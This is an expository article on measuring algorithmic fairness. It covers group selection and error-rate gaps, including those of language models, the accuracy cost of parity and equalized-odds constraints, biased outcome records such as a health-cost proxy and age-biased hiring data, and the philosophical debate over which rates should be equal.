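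A model can perform differently across groups because their members have different features or because the same features predict the outcome differently in each group. To separate these explanations, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reweighted the whole population until its features matched those of one racial or ethnic group. If a model then performs equally well on the reweighted population and on the group itself, the mix of features explains the group's results. On the income task, the mix of features explained much of the difference, and adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions only slightly. On another task from the same census survey, predicting which low-income people had public health insurance, the mix generally did not explain the differences, and adding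 race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Group-blind prediction was therefore close to optimal on the income task but not on the insurance task.

### Predictions by language models

Language models can make the same predictions from a written description of a person. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with classical models trained on the data, using random test sets that keep each dataset's base rates. The language models in the table received only a description of the task and the person, with no solved examples. The classical row averages four kinds of model. The paper reports the true-positive gap and the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, and the last column is calculated from these two figures.

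| Adult, men against women | Accuracy | Selection gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 26.2 points | 31.6 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 25.0 points | 28.9 points | 13.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 29.0 points | 14.2 points | 19.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 26.2 points | 17.9 points | 15.9 points |
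| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 44.5 points | 49.2 points | 33.6 points |

GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as the classical models, but its gap in true-positive rates between groups was three times as large. All five language models had selection gaps well above the base-rate gap of about 20 points. By McNamara's theorem, this can't happen when the groups have equal error rates.

The contrast is sharper on the COMPAS records. GPT-4o-mini and the classical models were both accurate about 64% or 65% of the time. The racial gap in predicted reoffending was 61 points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for the classical models. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap was 78 points for GPT-4o-mini and 24 for the classical models. Both kinds of model were given the same records, so base rates and weak features can't explain the difference. When predicting credit-card default, however, GPT-4o-mini had smaller gaps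 between age groups than the classical models, but larger gaps between men and women.

Earlier studies of language models had often reported smaller gaps, and Li and colleagues noticed that those studies used test sets with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. This balance gives both groups a base rate of 50%, so the base-rate term of the selection gap disappears. The researchers compared balanced and natural test sets from Adult, with 512 people in each and eight ways of choosing solved examples for the prompt. Switching from balanced to natural sets raised the selection gap by 138% on average and the true-positive gap by 50%.

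The first increase is expected from the identity. The second is harder to explain by base rates, because balancing a test set doesn't change which high-earning women a model classifies correctly. Sampling noise may be responsible. It inflates the average absolute gap, and a random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 20 high-earning women, compared with 128 in the balanced set.

Small technical choices can also change the gaps. Zhang and Chu used Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, to predict which of 20,000 Californians had jobs, again with natural base rates. It classed 45% as employed. The selection gap between men and women was 5.7 points, and the larger of the error-rate gaps was 5.2. Running the same model in FP8, a less precise number format that needs less computing power, raised the share classed as employed to 54% and lowered the gaps to 4.2 and 3.9,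 enough to pass an audit with a 5-point tolerance. With the cut-off reset to select as many people as before, the gaps were 5.4 and 4.8, so most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people.

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, classed fewer than one Californian in 1,000 as employed at a threshold of 1/2, although 45% had jobs. An audit of its selection rates would find almost no gap between the sexes, but only because the model selected almost nobody.

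Using loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) found in *Accept or Deny?* that some ways of turning a table row into text improved predictions but widened the gaps between groups.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists results for yes-or-no decisions. Gaps are in percentage points, and the positive outcome for COMPAS is a new arrest. In every row, at least one error-rate gap is more than half the size of the selection gap. The classical models on Adult come closest to the strong bell-curve test, where error rates barely differ, but they are still far from it. In that test, about 2% of predictions were wrong. None of these real tasks can be predicted that accurately, so they can't show how real gaps behave when prediction is nearly perfect.

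| Data and groups | Predictor | Base-rate gap | Predictive strength | Selection gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Rudoler and colleagues, combined models | about 20 | not reported | 17.6 | 12.2 | not reported |
| Adult, sex | Li and colleagues, classical models | about 20 | 85% accuracy | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Adult, sex | Li and colleagues, GPT-5 | about 20 | 83% accuracy | 26.2 | 31.6 | 13.8 |
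| Law School, white/non-white | Rudoler and colleagues, combined models | about 19, inferred from scores | not reported | 22.8 | 12.2 | not reported |
| California income, white/non-white | Cooper and colleagues | about 9 | about 78% accuracy | 9.2 | about 6 | about 3 |
| California income, sex | Zhang and Chu, logistic regression | not reported | AUC 0.90 | 13.8 | at most 8.8 | at most 8.8 |
| California employment, sex | Zhang and Chu, Mistral Small 3.2 | not reported | AUC 0.79 | 5.7 | at most 5.2 | at most 5.2 |
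| COMPAS, Black/white | ProPublica, COMPAS score | 12.1 | 65% accuracy | 24.0 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| COMPAS, race | Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | about 13 | 64% accuracy | 60.8 | 46.8 | 77.8 |

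## What it costs to equalize selection rates or error rates

An organisation can close any one of these gaps if it accepts more mistakes. The number of extra mistakes depends on which gap it closes and how well its data predict the outcome.

### The minimum error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, then

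error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

The proof starts from the earlier bound that a group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. Under parity, both groups have the same selection rate, q, so the error rate is at least |p_A − q| in A and at least |q − p_B| in B. These two distances add up to at least |p_A − p_B|, wherever q lies.

In the running example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.30, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. Without the constraint, a perfect predictor would make no errors.

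Suppose the programme has perfect foresight and admits 35% of each group. In A, it admits 350 of the 500 people who would complete and refuses the other 150. In B, it admits all 200 who would complete, then fills the remaining 150 places with people who would drop out. The error rate is 15% in both groups, but the true-positive rates are now 70% in A and 100% in B, and the false-positive rates are 0% in A and 19% in B.

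Any common rate from 20% to 50% produces 300 mistakes, and the choice of rate only changes how they are divided between the groups. At 20%, the programme refuses 300 capable people in A and makes no mistakes in B. At 50%, it makes no mistakes in A and admits 300 people from B who would drop out. If the programme allowed a 10-point gap in selection rates, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to only 20 points, or 200 mistakes.

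The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can therefore still be small when one group is a small minority.

### Better prediction makes parity more expensive

The bound has no effect on the weak bell-curve test, whose errors of 30.9% and 18.6% already add up to more than 30 points. Parity still raises overall error there, but by less. The table gives the lowest possible overall error for each test, assuming equal-sized groups and equal weight on both kinds of mistake.

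| | Strong test (d = 4) | Weak test (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| Equalized odds | 2.2% | 27.7% |
| Demographic parity | 15.0% | 29.5% |

The middle row shows the group-blind cut-off, which in this model is also the most accurate rule with equal error rates. As the test improves, the accuracy lost by using this cut-off falls from 3 points to 0.2, while the accuracy lost by equalizing selection rates rises from 5 points to 13.

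With the weak test, many decisions are close calls, and the programme can reverse them with little loss of accuracy. To reach parity with the strong test, it has to reverse decisions it is almost certain about. It would refuse people in A unless their probability of completing was above 99.7%, and admit people in B whose probability was as low as 0.3%.

Closing part of the gap adds proportionally less error than closing all of it. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further reduction of the same size adds at least as much error as the one before. With the weak test, halving the selection gap from 44 points to 22 adds 1.2 points of error, and removing the other half adds another 3.5.

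### Separate thresholds

Without a constraint, the programme admits everyone with a score above 1/2. Refusing someone with a higher score s adds 2s − 1 expected mistakes, and admitting someone with a lower score adds 1 − 2s. Changing a decision therefore adds the fewest expected mistakes when the person's score is near 1/2, so the most accurate rule under parity raises the threshold in A and lowers it in B until the selection rates match.

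If the groups are the same size, the two thresholds move by the same amount, to 70% and 30% for the weak test. A smaller group's threshold moves further because each person in it has more effect on the group's selection rate. Zeng and colleagues derive a formula in which the shift is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population.

Equal opportunity also gives each group its own threshold, but the calculation weights each person by their chance of completing, since only completers affect the true-positive rate. For both bell-curve tests, the thresholds are 65% in A and 32% in B.

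Some organisations can't use group membership when making decisions, or may not be allowed to use it. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023) derive the best rule for that case in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*. The rule uses the other features to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. Under parity or equal opportunity, it then reverses the decisions whose reversal narrows the gap most per expected mistake.

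### Adjusting an existing score

Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust a score without retraining the model or seeing the features. The method needs only the scores, groups and outcomes of past cases.

Each group's ROC curve plots its true-positive rate on the vertical axis against its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the admission threshold changes. The curve starts in the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is so high that the programme admits nobody. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the programme admits everyone, at the top-right corner. The more informative the score, the closer the curve comes to the top-left corner.

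For equal opportunity, the programme picks a point at the same height on each group's curve. Equalized odds is harder because both groups need the same point, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. The programme can solve this by drawing lots to decide which of two thresholds applies to each person, which puts the group's rates on the straight line between the two thresholds' points. It can then reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, which represents decisions no better than chance. The points available to both groups lie on or under both curves, so the best choice is on the lower curve. Where the curves differ, the group with the higher one loses accuracy.

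The original entrance test has a false-positive rate of 24% and a true-positive rate of 96% in group A, and rates of 5% and 80% in group B. Plotting one point per group and joining each to the two corners, where the programme admits no one or everyone, gives two bent lines. They cross at a false-positive rate of 20.8% and a true-positive rate of 83.3%. To reach that point, the programme admits a random 87% of those who pass in A. In B, it admits everyone who passes and a random one in six of those who fail.

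| Most accurate rule | Admitted, A | Admitted, B | Completers admitted, A | Completers admitted, B | Mistakes per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 600 | 200 | 480 | 160 | 220 |
| Equal opportunity | 500 | 200 | 400 | 160 | 280 |
| Equalized odds | 521 | 333 | 417 | 167 | 388 |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 200 | 160 | 160 | 460 |

With only two score levels, equal opportunity and parity also require lots. With a continuous score, equal opportunity needs only two fixed thresholds.

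Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is Bayes-optimal, no other use of the same features can do better than adjusting that score under the same constraint. But the adjustment can't make up for poor features, and they recommend it only when collecting better ones is no longer an option.

### The credit-score case

They tested the method on 301,536 credit scores of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans from 2003. They counted a person as repaying if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so an unrepaid loan loses about 4.6 times as much as a repaid one earns. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of the maximum, which it earns by setting each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group's borrowers repay.

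| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single threshold, Black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay. Under parity, they were more likely to qualify. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were most informative about white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra information. Equalized odds also made it slightly harder for people who would repay to get loans, whatever their group.

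These profits are for a hypothetical lender. Also, at the usual cut-off score, about 18% of people fall behind on at least one account, while about 2% default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome partly because it makes the difference between their two criteria easier to see.

### Eight tests of the method

The open-source toolkit Fairlearn has a tool for this kind of adjustment. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied it to two or three models in each of eight evaluations. One set of runs aimed for demographic parity and another for equalized odds. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Gaps are in percentage points between the most and least selected groups, and the table reports the larger of the two error-rate gaps.

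| Data and groups | Selection gap, before → after parity | Error-rate gap, before → after equalized odds | Accuracy lost under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 85.7 → 57.1 | 100.0 → 65.9 | none |
| Census income, race | 30.2 → 37.3 | 76.7 → 41.7 | at most 3.5 |
| Bar passage, race | 35.1 → 3.0 | 52.8 → 0.7 | not reported |
| Bar passage again, race not an input | 34.2 → 1.4 | 51.8 → 1.6 | 15.9 |
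| Consumer loans, income band | 2.4 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 4.9 | not reported |
| Farm loans, business type | 0.9 → 3.1 | 7.3 → 17.7 | not reported |
| Health-care use, race | 9.2 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 3.9 | 7.1 to 13.3 |
| School mathematics, sex | 23.7 → 21.5 | 31.4 → 11.4 | 7.6 |

Across all models, the parity adjustment narrowed the selection gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap began below 5 points. Narla concludes that organisations should measure the gap before they try to correct it.

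Most of the failures with large initial gaps come from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and one person can move such a group's rate by as much as 100 points. Among groups with at least 30 people, the COMPAS gap fell from 36.1 points to 20.0 and the census gap from 30.2 to 7.8. With this restriction, the adjustment helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was a random forest predicting school results, whose gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. That model had memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on the same records worked poorly on others. When Narla chose them on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

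The evidence of harm at small initial gaps is weaker, because it comes from only four cases, the selection gap widened by about 2 points at most, and the runs used a single random seed. But the adjustment still changed the farm-loan model in a way that matters, raising the share of businesses predicted to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, when only 5% defaulted. For consumer loans, predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income band, twice the true rate. An auditor who checked only the ratio between bands would have found near-perfect parity.

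A second possible cause of those jumps also affects the accuracy column. The original models used a threshold of 1/2, but the tool maximised the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, which favours more positive predictions when the outcome is rare. Narla did not run that objective without a fairness constraint, so the 15.9 points of accuracy lost on bar passage cannot be attributed to parity alone. A random forest reduced the gap by nearly as much and lost 1 point.

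Part of the measured loss of accuracy may also come from methods that make more mistakes than necessary. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimated the lowest error achievable at each size of gap. They applied the best group-specific thresholds to a probability for each person and added up the expected mistakes. On synthetic data, images and Adult, three established methods made more mistakes than this minimum at the same gap. A fourth fell below it under parity, but that method computes an optimistic bound, not an error that a classifier could achieve. On Adult, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so the accuracy of the estimated minimum depends on that model.

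All these costs count mistakes against the recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, a constraint may bring decisions closer to the truth.

### Making one group worse off

In the entrance-test table, 80 capable applicants in A lose their places under equal opportunity and 320 do under parity, but no one in B gains a place under either. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and argues that it is rarely justified.

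In their example, a screening system misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients, but this will lead to more unnecessary scans. At some point they will accept no more false alarms. They can still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves some white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patient.

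Developers can lower one group's rate without noticing. Equal opportunity is satisfied by any true-positive rate that the groups share, and developers usually choose the most accurate option, which changes uncertain decisions in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult dataset with a more flexible model, each of three constraints raised the relevant rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. A report that gives only the gap between the groups doesn't show that one group's rate fell.

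How far a rule levels down also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The entrance-test rules treat both kinds as equally bad. If missing a capable applicant were more than about 1.35 times as bad as admitting someone who drops out, the least harmful way to reach parity would be to admit 600 people from B and leave A's admissions unchanged. The levelling-down objection is also weaker when places are limited. If 800 places are split evenly, every place that A loses goes to someone in B, although 150 fewer people would complete the programme.

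As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose levelling up, which means setting a minimum rate for every group. The programme could require a true-positive rate of at least 90%, which A already meets. Because the test doesn't distinguish among people who fail it, the programme would have to admit half of them in B to reach that rate. That is 400 people, of whom 20 would complete. Nobody would lose a place, but the programme would make 360 more mistakes overall.

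Hardt and colleagues defend the loss from equalizing error rates as an incentive for companies to improve their predictions. Without a constraint, the people whom a model predicts badly are harmed by its uncertainty, and a company has little reason to study a small group. Under equalized odds, the company bears the loss and can reduce it by collecting better data.

Suppose B had only 20 applicants. The entrance test makes fewer than two mistakes among them, so an unconstrained programme would gain almost nothing from a better test for B. Under equalized odds, B's lower curve limits what the programme can do in A and causes about 47 extra mistakes there. A perfect test for B's 20 applicants would remove those extra mistakes.

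In the bell-curve example, replacing the weak test with the strong one cuts the overall error by 23 points without a constraint, by 25 or 26 points under equalized odds and by only about 14 under parity. Better information is therefore slightly more valuable under equalized odds than without a constraint, and less valuable under parity.

Hardt and colleagues offer no evidence that lenders or employers respond to this incentive. The incentive also depends on better data being available at a reasonable price. Until the programme has that data, it keeps refusing 79 people in A at random, 63 of whom would have completed the course.

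## When the recorded outcomes are biased or incomplete

An error rate measures how often decisions disagree with recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong more often for one group, a predictor can seem equally accurate in both groups while rejecting many capable people in one of them.

### The same records with different truths

Suppose the training programme once admitted all 2,000 applicants, so it has an outcome on file for everyone. In each group, 500 of the 1,000 people completed the course. The office recorded every completion in A but only 40% of those in B, because most of B attended sites that rarely filed certificates. The file shows 500 completions in A and 200 in B, the same base rates of 50% and 20% as before.

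A predictor that matches the file perfectly selects exactly those 500 and 200 people.

| | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| True-positive rate, by the file | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| False-positive rate, by the file | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| True-positive rate, in truth | 100% | 40% | 60 points |
| False-positive rate, in truth | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first three rows are the same as for the perfect predictor at the start, where the records were correct. Every decision in that example was right, so closing the selection gap would have required deliberate mistakes. Here the true base rates are equal, the whole selection gap comes from bad recording, and the programme refuses 300 capable people in B.

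Many other truths fit the same file. If the office never records a dropout as a completion, then

recorded base rate = true base rate × share of completions recorded.

B's recorded completion rate of 20% could reflect a true rate of 20% with every completion recorded, a true rate of 50% with 40% of completions recorded, or a true rate of 80% with 25% recorded. In the last case, B would have the higher true completion rate. If a predictor matches the recorded outcomes, its true-positive rate for actual completions in each group equals the share of that group's completions that were recorded, which the file doesn't contain.

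The programme has to get evidence from outside the file. It could telephone 100 random people from the 800 in B with no recorded completion. If the file is right, none of them finished, but if the office lost 60% of B's certificates, about 38 did.

### What no test of the scores can settle

Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the predictions, the outcomes and the groups. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups are all oblivious. An oblivious test must give the same result in any two situations where those three things have the same joint distribution, as they do in the two versions of the running example.

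Hardt and colleagues prove the point with a subtler pair of situations, both with correct records. In the first, the outcome occurs for 88% of one group and 12% of the other. The available features are a test result, which behaves like the bell-curve test with d = 2, and a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. The most accurate score adds a bonus for members of the group with the higher base rate. In the second, the outcome depends only on something like income, which is distributed differently in the two groups, and the most accurate score is income itself.

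Many people would describe the bonus as profiling but consider the income score reasonable, or at least less objectionable. Yet the outcomes, groups and most accurate scores have the same joint distribution in both situations, and so do the outcomes, groups and best scores that satisfy equalized odds. Enforcing equalized odds removes the bonus in one situation, but in the other it gives people with the same income different scores because they belong to different groups.

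Access to the features isn't enough either, because the income-like feature could be the sum of the other two. An auditor also needs to know what the features mean or what causes what. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating their criterion proves whether a system is fair. They also advise developers to examine how the outcome was measured, since the measurement may be biased.

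Better statistics can't solve this problem. Rudoler and colleagues' confidence intervals measure uncertainty about the relation between the features and the recorded outcome, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the records are reliable.

### Where a base-rate difference comes from

A recorded difference in base rates has several possible sources, and more than one may be present. The table shows each source separately, assuming a predictor that matches the records perfectly.

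| Source | Example | Selection gap | Error-rate gap, by the records | Error-rate gap, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different circumstances | More people in B move away mid-course | Yes | No | No |
| Unjust causes of a real difference | Discrimination left B with worse schooling | Yes | No | No |
| Biased measurement | The office loses B's certificates | Yes | No | Yes |
| A poor proxy | "Completed" means "found a job afterwards", and employers favour A | Yes | No | Yes |
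| Outcomes seen only for selected people | Past staff refused more capable people in B, and the file counts refusals as dropouts | Yes | No | Yes |

A selection gap can therefore show that something differs between the groups, but it can't identify the source. If predictions match the records perfectly, error rates measured against those records don't differ between groups, whichever of the five sources is present. Only error rates measured against the true outcomes can distinguish the last three sources from real differences, and they can't show whether the causes of those differences are just.

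With an imperfect predictor, error rates can also differ because the features are weak, as in the bell-curve example. The sources can offset each other. If B's true base rate were higher and the office lost enough of B's certificates, the selection gap could disappear.

The situation in the last row is common, because lenders rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The original entrance test had true-positive rates of 96% in A and 80% in B. If the programme counted everyone it refused as a dropout, the data would show no capable applicants among those refused, and both rates would appear to be 100%. If an auditor instead dropped the refused applicants from the data, the error rates would be meaningless, but the auditor could still calculate the positive predictive value, which is 80% in each group.

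### Health costs as a proxy for illness

The best-known case of a poor proxy comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th.

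The score predicted a patient's medical costs for the following year without using race. It was close to calibrated for costs. At the median score, the following year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients all reduce the care they receive.

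A comparison of selection rates would have made the score look biased in favor of Black patients, when it was biased against them. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, counted in patient-years, but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified about 1.6 times as often as White patients. They were sicker on average, and the score reflected only part of that difference.

To estimate the shortfall, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which are not known when the prediction is made.

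Their other experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome to predict. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predictions, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

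Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores.

The number of diagnosed conditions is an imperfect measure of illness, because people who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed disease. But Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so counting undiagnosed disease would probably make the gap larger. The laboratory results also don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis.

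### Hiring data checked against an experiment

In hiring, the recorded outcome is often an employer's own decision, so the records include any discrimination by the employer. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, could check for this because their data came from an audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications. The researchers sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, varying the applicant's age while keeping skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the groups were comparable, the callback rates would have been about equal without age discrimination.

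Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, then tried a common remedy: deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model selected the 16% of test applicants it ranked highest. A false positive was a selected applicant labeled "no callback".

They checked the results against both the employers' decisions and repaired labels. To repair the labels, they estimated how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on age. They then removed callbacks from the young applicants who seemed to have gained most from their age, and gave callbacks to the older applicants who seemed to have lost most, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The table gives the results for a random forest.

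| Training data | Labels used for the check | False-positive rate, young minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Recorded | +3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalized | Recorded | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalized | Repaired | +4.2 points |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | +1.7 points |

On the recorded labels, the remedy had slightly overcorrected in favour of older applicants, but on the repaired labels the same model still favoured younger ones. A neural network trained with the same remedy had a gap of 9.5 points on the repaired labels. When the researchers resampled the data to double the difference in callback rates, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on the recorded labels and +13.3 points on the repaired ones.

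The experiment gives good reason to equalize the callback rates, but not to change any particular labels. The choice of labels depends on a statistical model, which therefore affects the size of the measured gap. The predictors were also weak, with AUCs below 0.6, and nobody knows which of the fictitious applicants deserved a callback. The change of sign is still a serious warning for anyone who audits a hiring model against past hiring decisions.

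### When a fairness constraint repairs the records

If the programme's office in the earlier example had lost 60% of B's certificates at random, the features would identify exactly which 500 people in each group are capable, but would give no information about whose certificates went missing. Only 40% of the capable people in B would be recorded as completing, so an unconstrained predictor would give each of them a 40% chance. With a threshold of 1/2, it would select no one from B.

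Requiring equal opportunity corrects this completely, even when it is measured on the same faulty file. Admitting all 500 capable people in B counts as 300 mistakes, 100 more than refusing them. But refusing them would mean refusing everyone in A as well, which would add 500 mistakes. Among predictors that satisfy equal opportunity, the one with the fewest recorded mistakes therefore admits every capable person in both groups and nobody else.

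Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general version. They assume that the groups have equal true base rates and that the Bayes-optimal rule selects the same share of each. The rule is wrong with the same probability, η, for everyone. Group B makes up a share r of the population. Its true positives stay in the data with probability β₁ and its true negatives with probability β₀, and the office then relabels a share ν of the remaining positives as negatives. With enough data, equal opportunity recovers the Bayes-optimal rule if

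(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, the constrained predictor does better on the records by refusing everyone, and if the second fails, by admitting everyone. A large, accurately recorded group A prevents both outcomes. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, both conditions hold for any amount of these biases, short of losing every positive. In the running example, the method would fail if B made up more than five-sixths of the applicants.

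Other remedies recover the optimal rule in fewer situations. In the table below, "reweighting" means giving group B's recorded positives extra weight until the groups' recorded base rates match.

| What happens to B's records, at random | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positives go missing | Recovers, within limits | Recovers, within limits | Recovers |
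| Some positives become negatives | Recovers, within limits | Fails | Recovers |
| Both, and negatives may go missing too | Recovers, within limits | Fails | Fails |

Equal opportunity works because random losses leave the recorded true-positive rate unchanged. The 200 recorded completers in B are a random sample of the 500 real ones, so any rule admits the same share of both. The recorded false-positive rate changes because the 800 recorded dropouts include the other 300 real completers. The truly optimal rule admits those 300, so its recorded false-positive rate is 37.5% in B and 0% in A, which violates equalized odds.

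Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, which fails when people are missing from the data. If 300 capable people in B had left no record, the optimal rule would select 200 of the remaining 700, or 29%, compared with 50% in A. Parity can work when people are mislabelled, though Blum and Stangl call it inadequate there too. If certificates are lost at random, the optimal rule selects half of each group, and parity recovers that rule, as equal opportunity does. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later derived conditions under which parity recovers the optimal rule. They also proved that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary for equal opportunity to do so, and that repeated rounds of bias can eventually make equal opportunity fail.

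These guarantees require equal true base rates, which we can't confirm from the file. Suppose the recorded outcomes were accurate and only 40% of those 500 people in B would really complete. The data would look the same, and enforcing equal opportunity would again mean admitting all 500, but this time it would add 100 real mistakes.

The losses must also be unrelated to the features. When the office lost certificates at particular sites and the predictor could learn which sites, the predictor's recorded true-positive rate was already 100% in both groups. Enforcing equal opportunity would change nothing, and the programme would still refuse 300 capable people. Parity at a 50% selection rate would require the programme to admit another 300 people from B. If it had to pick them at random from the 800 without a recorded completion, only about 112 would be capable.

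This may help explain the hiring results. Deleting older applicants without callbacks has much the same effect as Blum and Stangl's reweighting, which works when mislabelling is random. But employers' age discrimination may have depended on the job or on other details of the résumé, and a model could learn that pattern even after the deletions made the overall callback rates match.

Developers who know how the bias arose can model it directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does this with a Bayesian network that describes how the true features and outcomes lead to the recorded ones. The correction depends on that description being right. Sharma and Deshpande caution that the simple bias models in their proofs can't faithfully represent historical and social biases, which build up through complex interactions over time.

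## Arguments over which rates should be equal

Even with accurate records, people would dispute which rates should be equal across groups. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have defended equal error rates, a single risk threshold for everyone, average scores that follow the base rates, and equal selection rates. The training programme's selection rule would depend on which of these criteria it adopted.

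### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues argue that a sound fairness criterion should allow a perfect predictor, because a programme that admits exactly the people who would complete the course "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Equalized odds allows such a programme, but demographic parity forbids it whenever base rates differ between groups.

When groups have different base rates, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. This is a good argument against demographic parity, provided that the outcome is worth predicting and the records are right. It is a much weaker argument for equalized odds, because a perfect predictor also satisfies calibration and predictive parity. Equalized odds permits some terrible predictors too. If a programme refused everyone who would complete it and admitted everyone who would drop out, both groups would have a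 true-positive rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%.

Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, generalizes the point by asking which scores would meet a criterion however the population is divided into groups. Only a perfect score is calibrated for every division. Equalized odds also allows any score that gives one number to everyone with the outcome and one number to everyone without it, even if those without it get the higher number.

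The other argument for equal error rates is that people with the same outcome should face the same risk of a mistake. With the entrance test, a capable applicant's risk of refusal is 4% in group A and 20% in group B. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that errors should be looked at before calibration because calibration concerns how far to believe a score, while fairness usually concerns how to treat people.

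Hellman focuses mainly on the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. For the entrance test, this is 24/4 = 6 in A and 5/20 = 0.25 in B. Hellman takes such a difference as a reason to suspect biased data or an algorithm that compounds an earlier injustice, but doesn't consider it unfair in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly hold that unequal ratios are initial evidence that a decision-maker cares less about one group.

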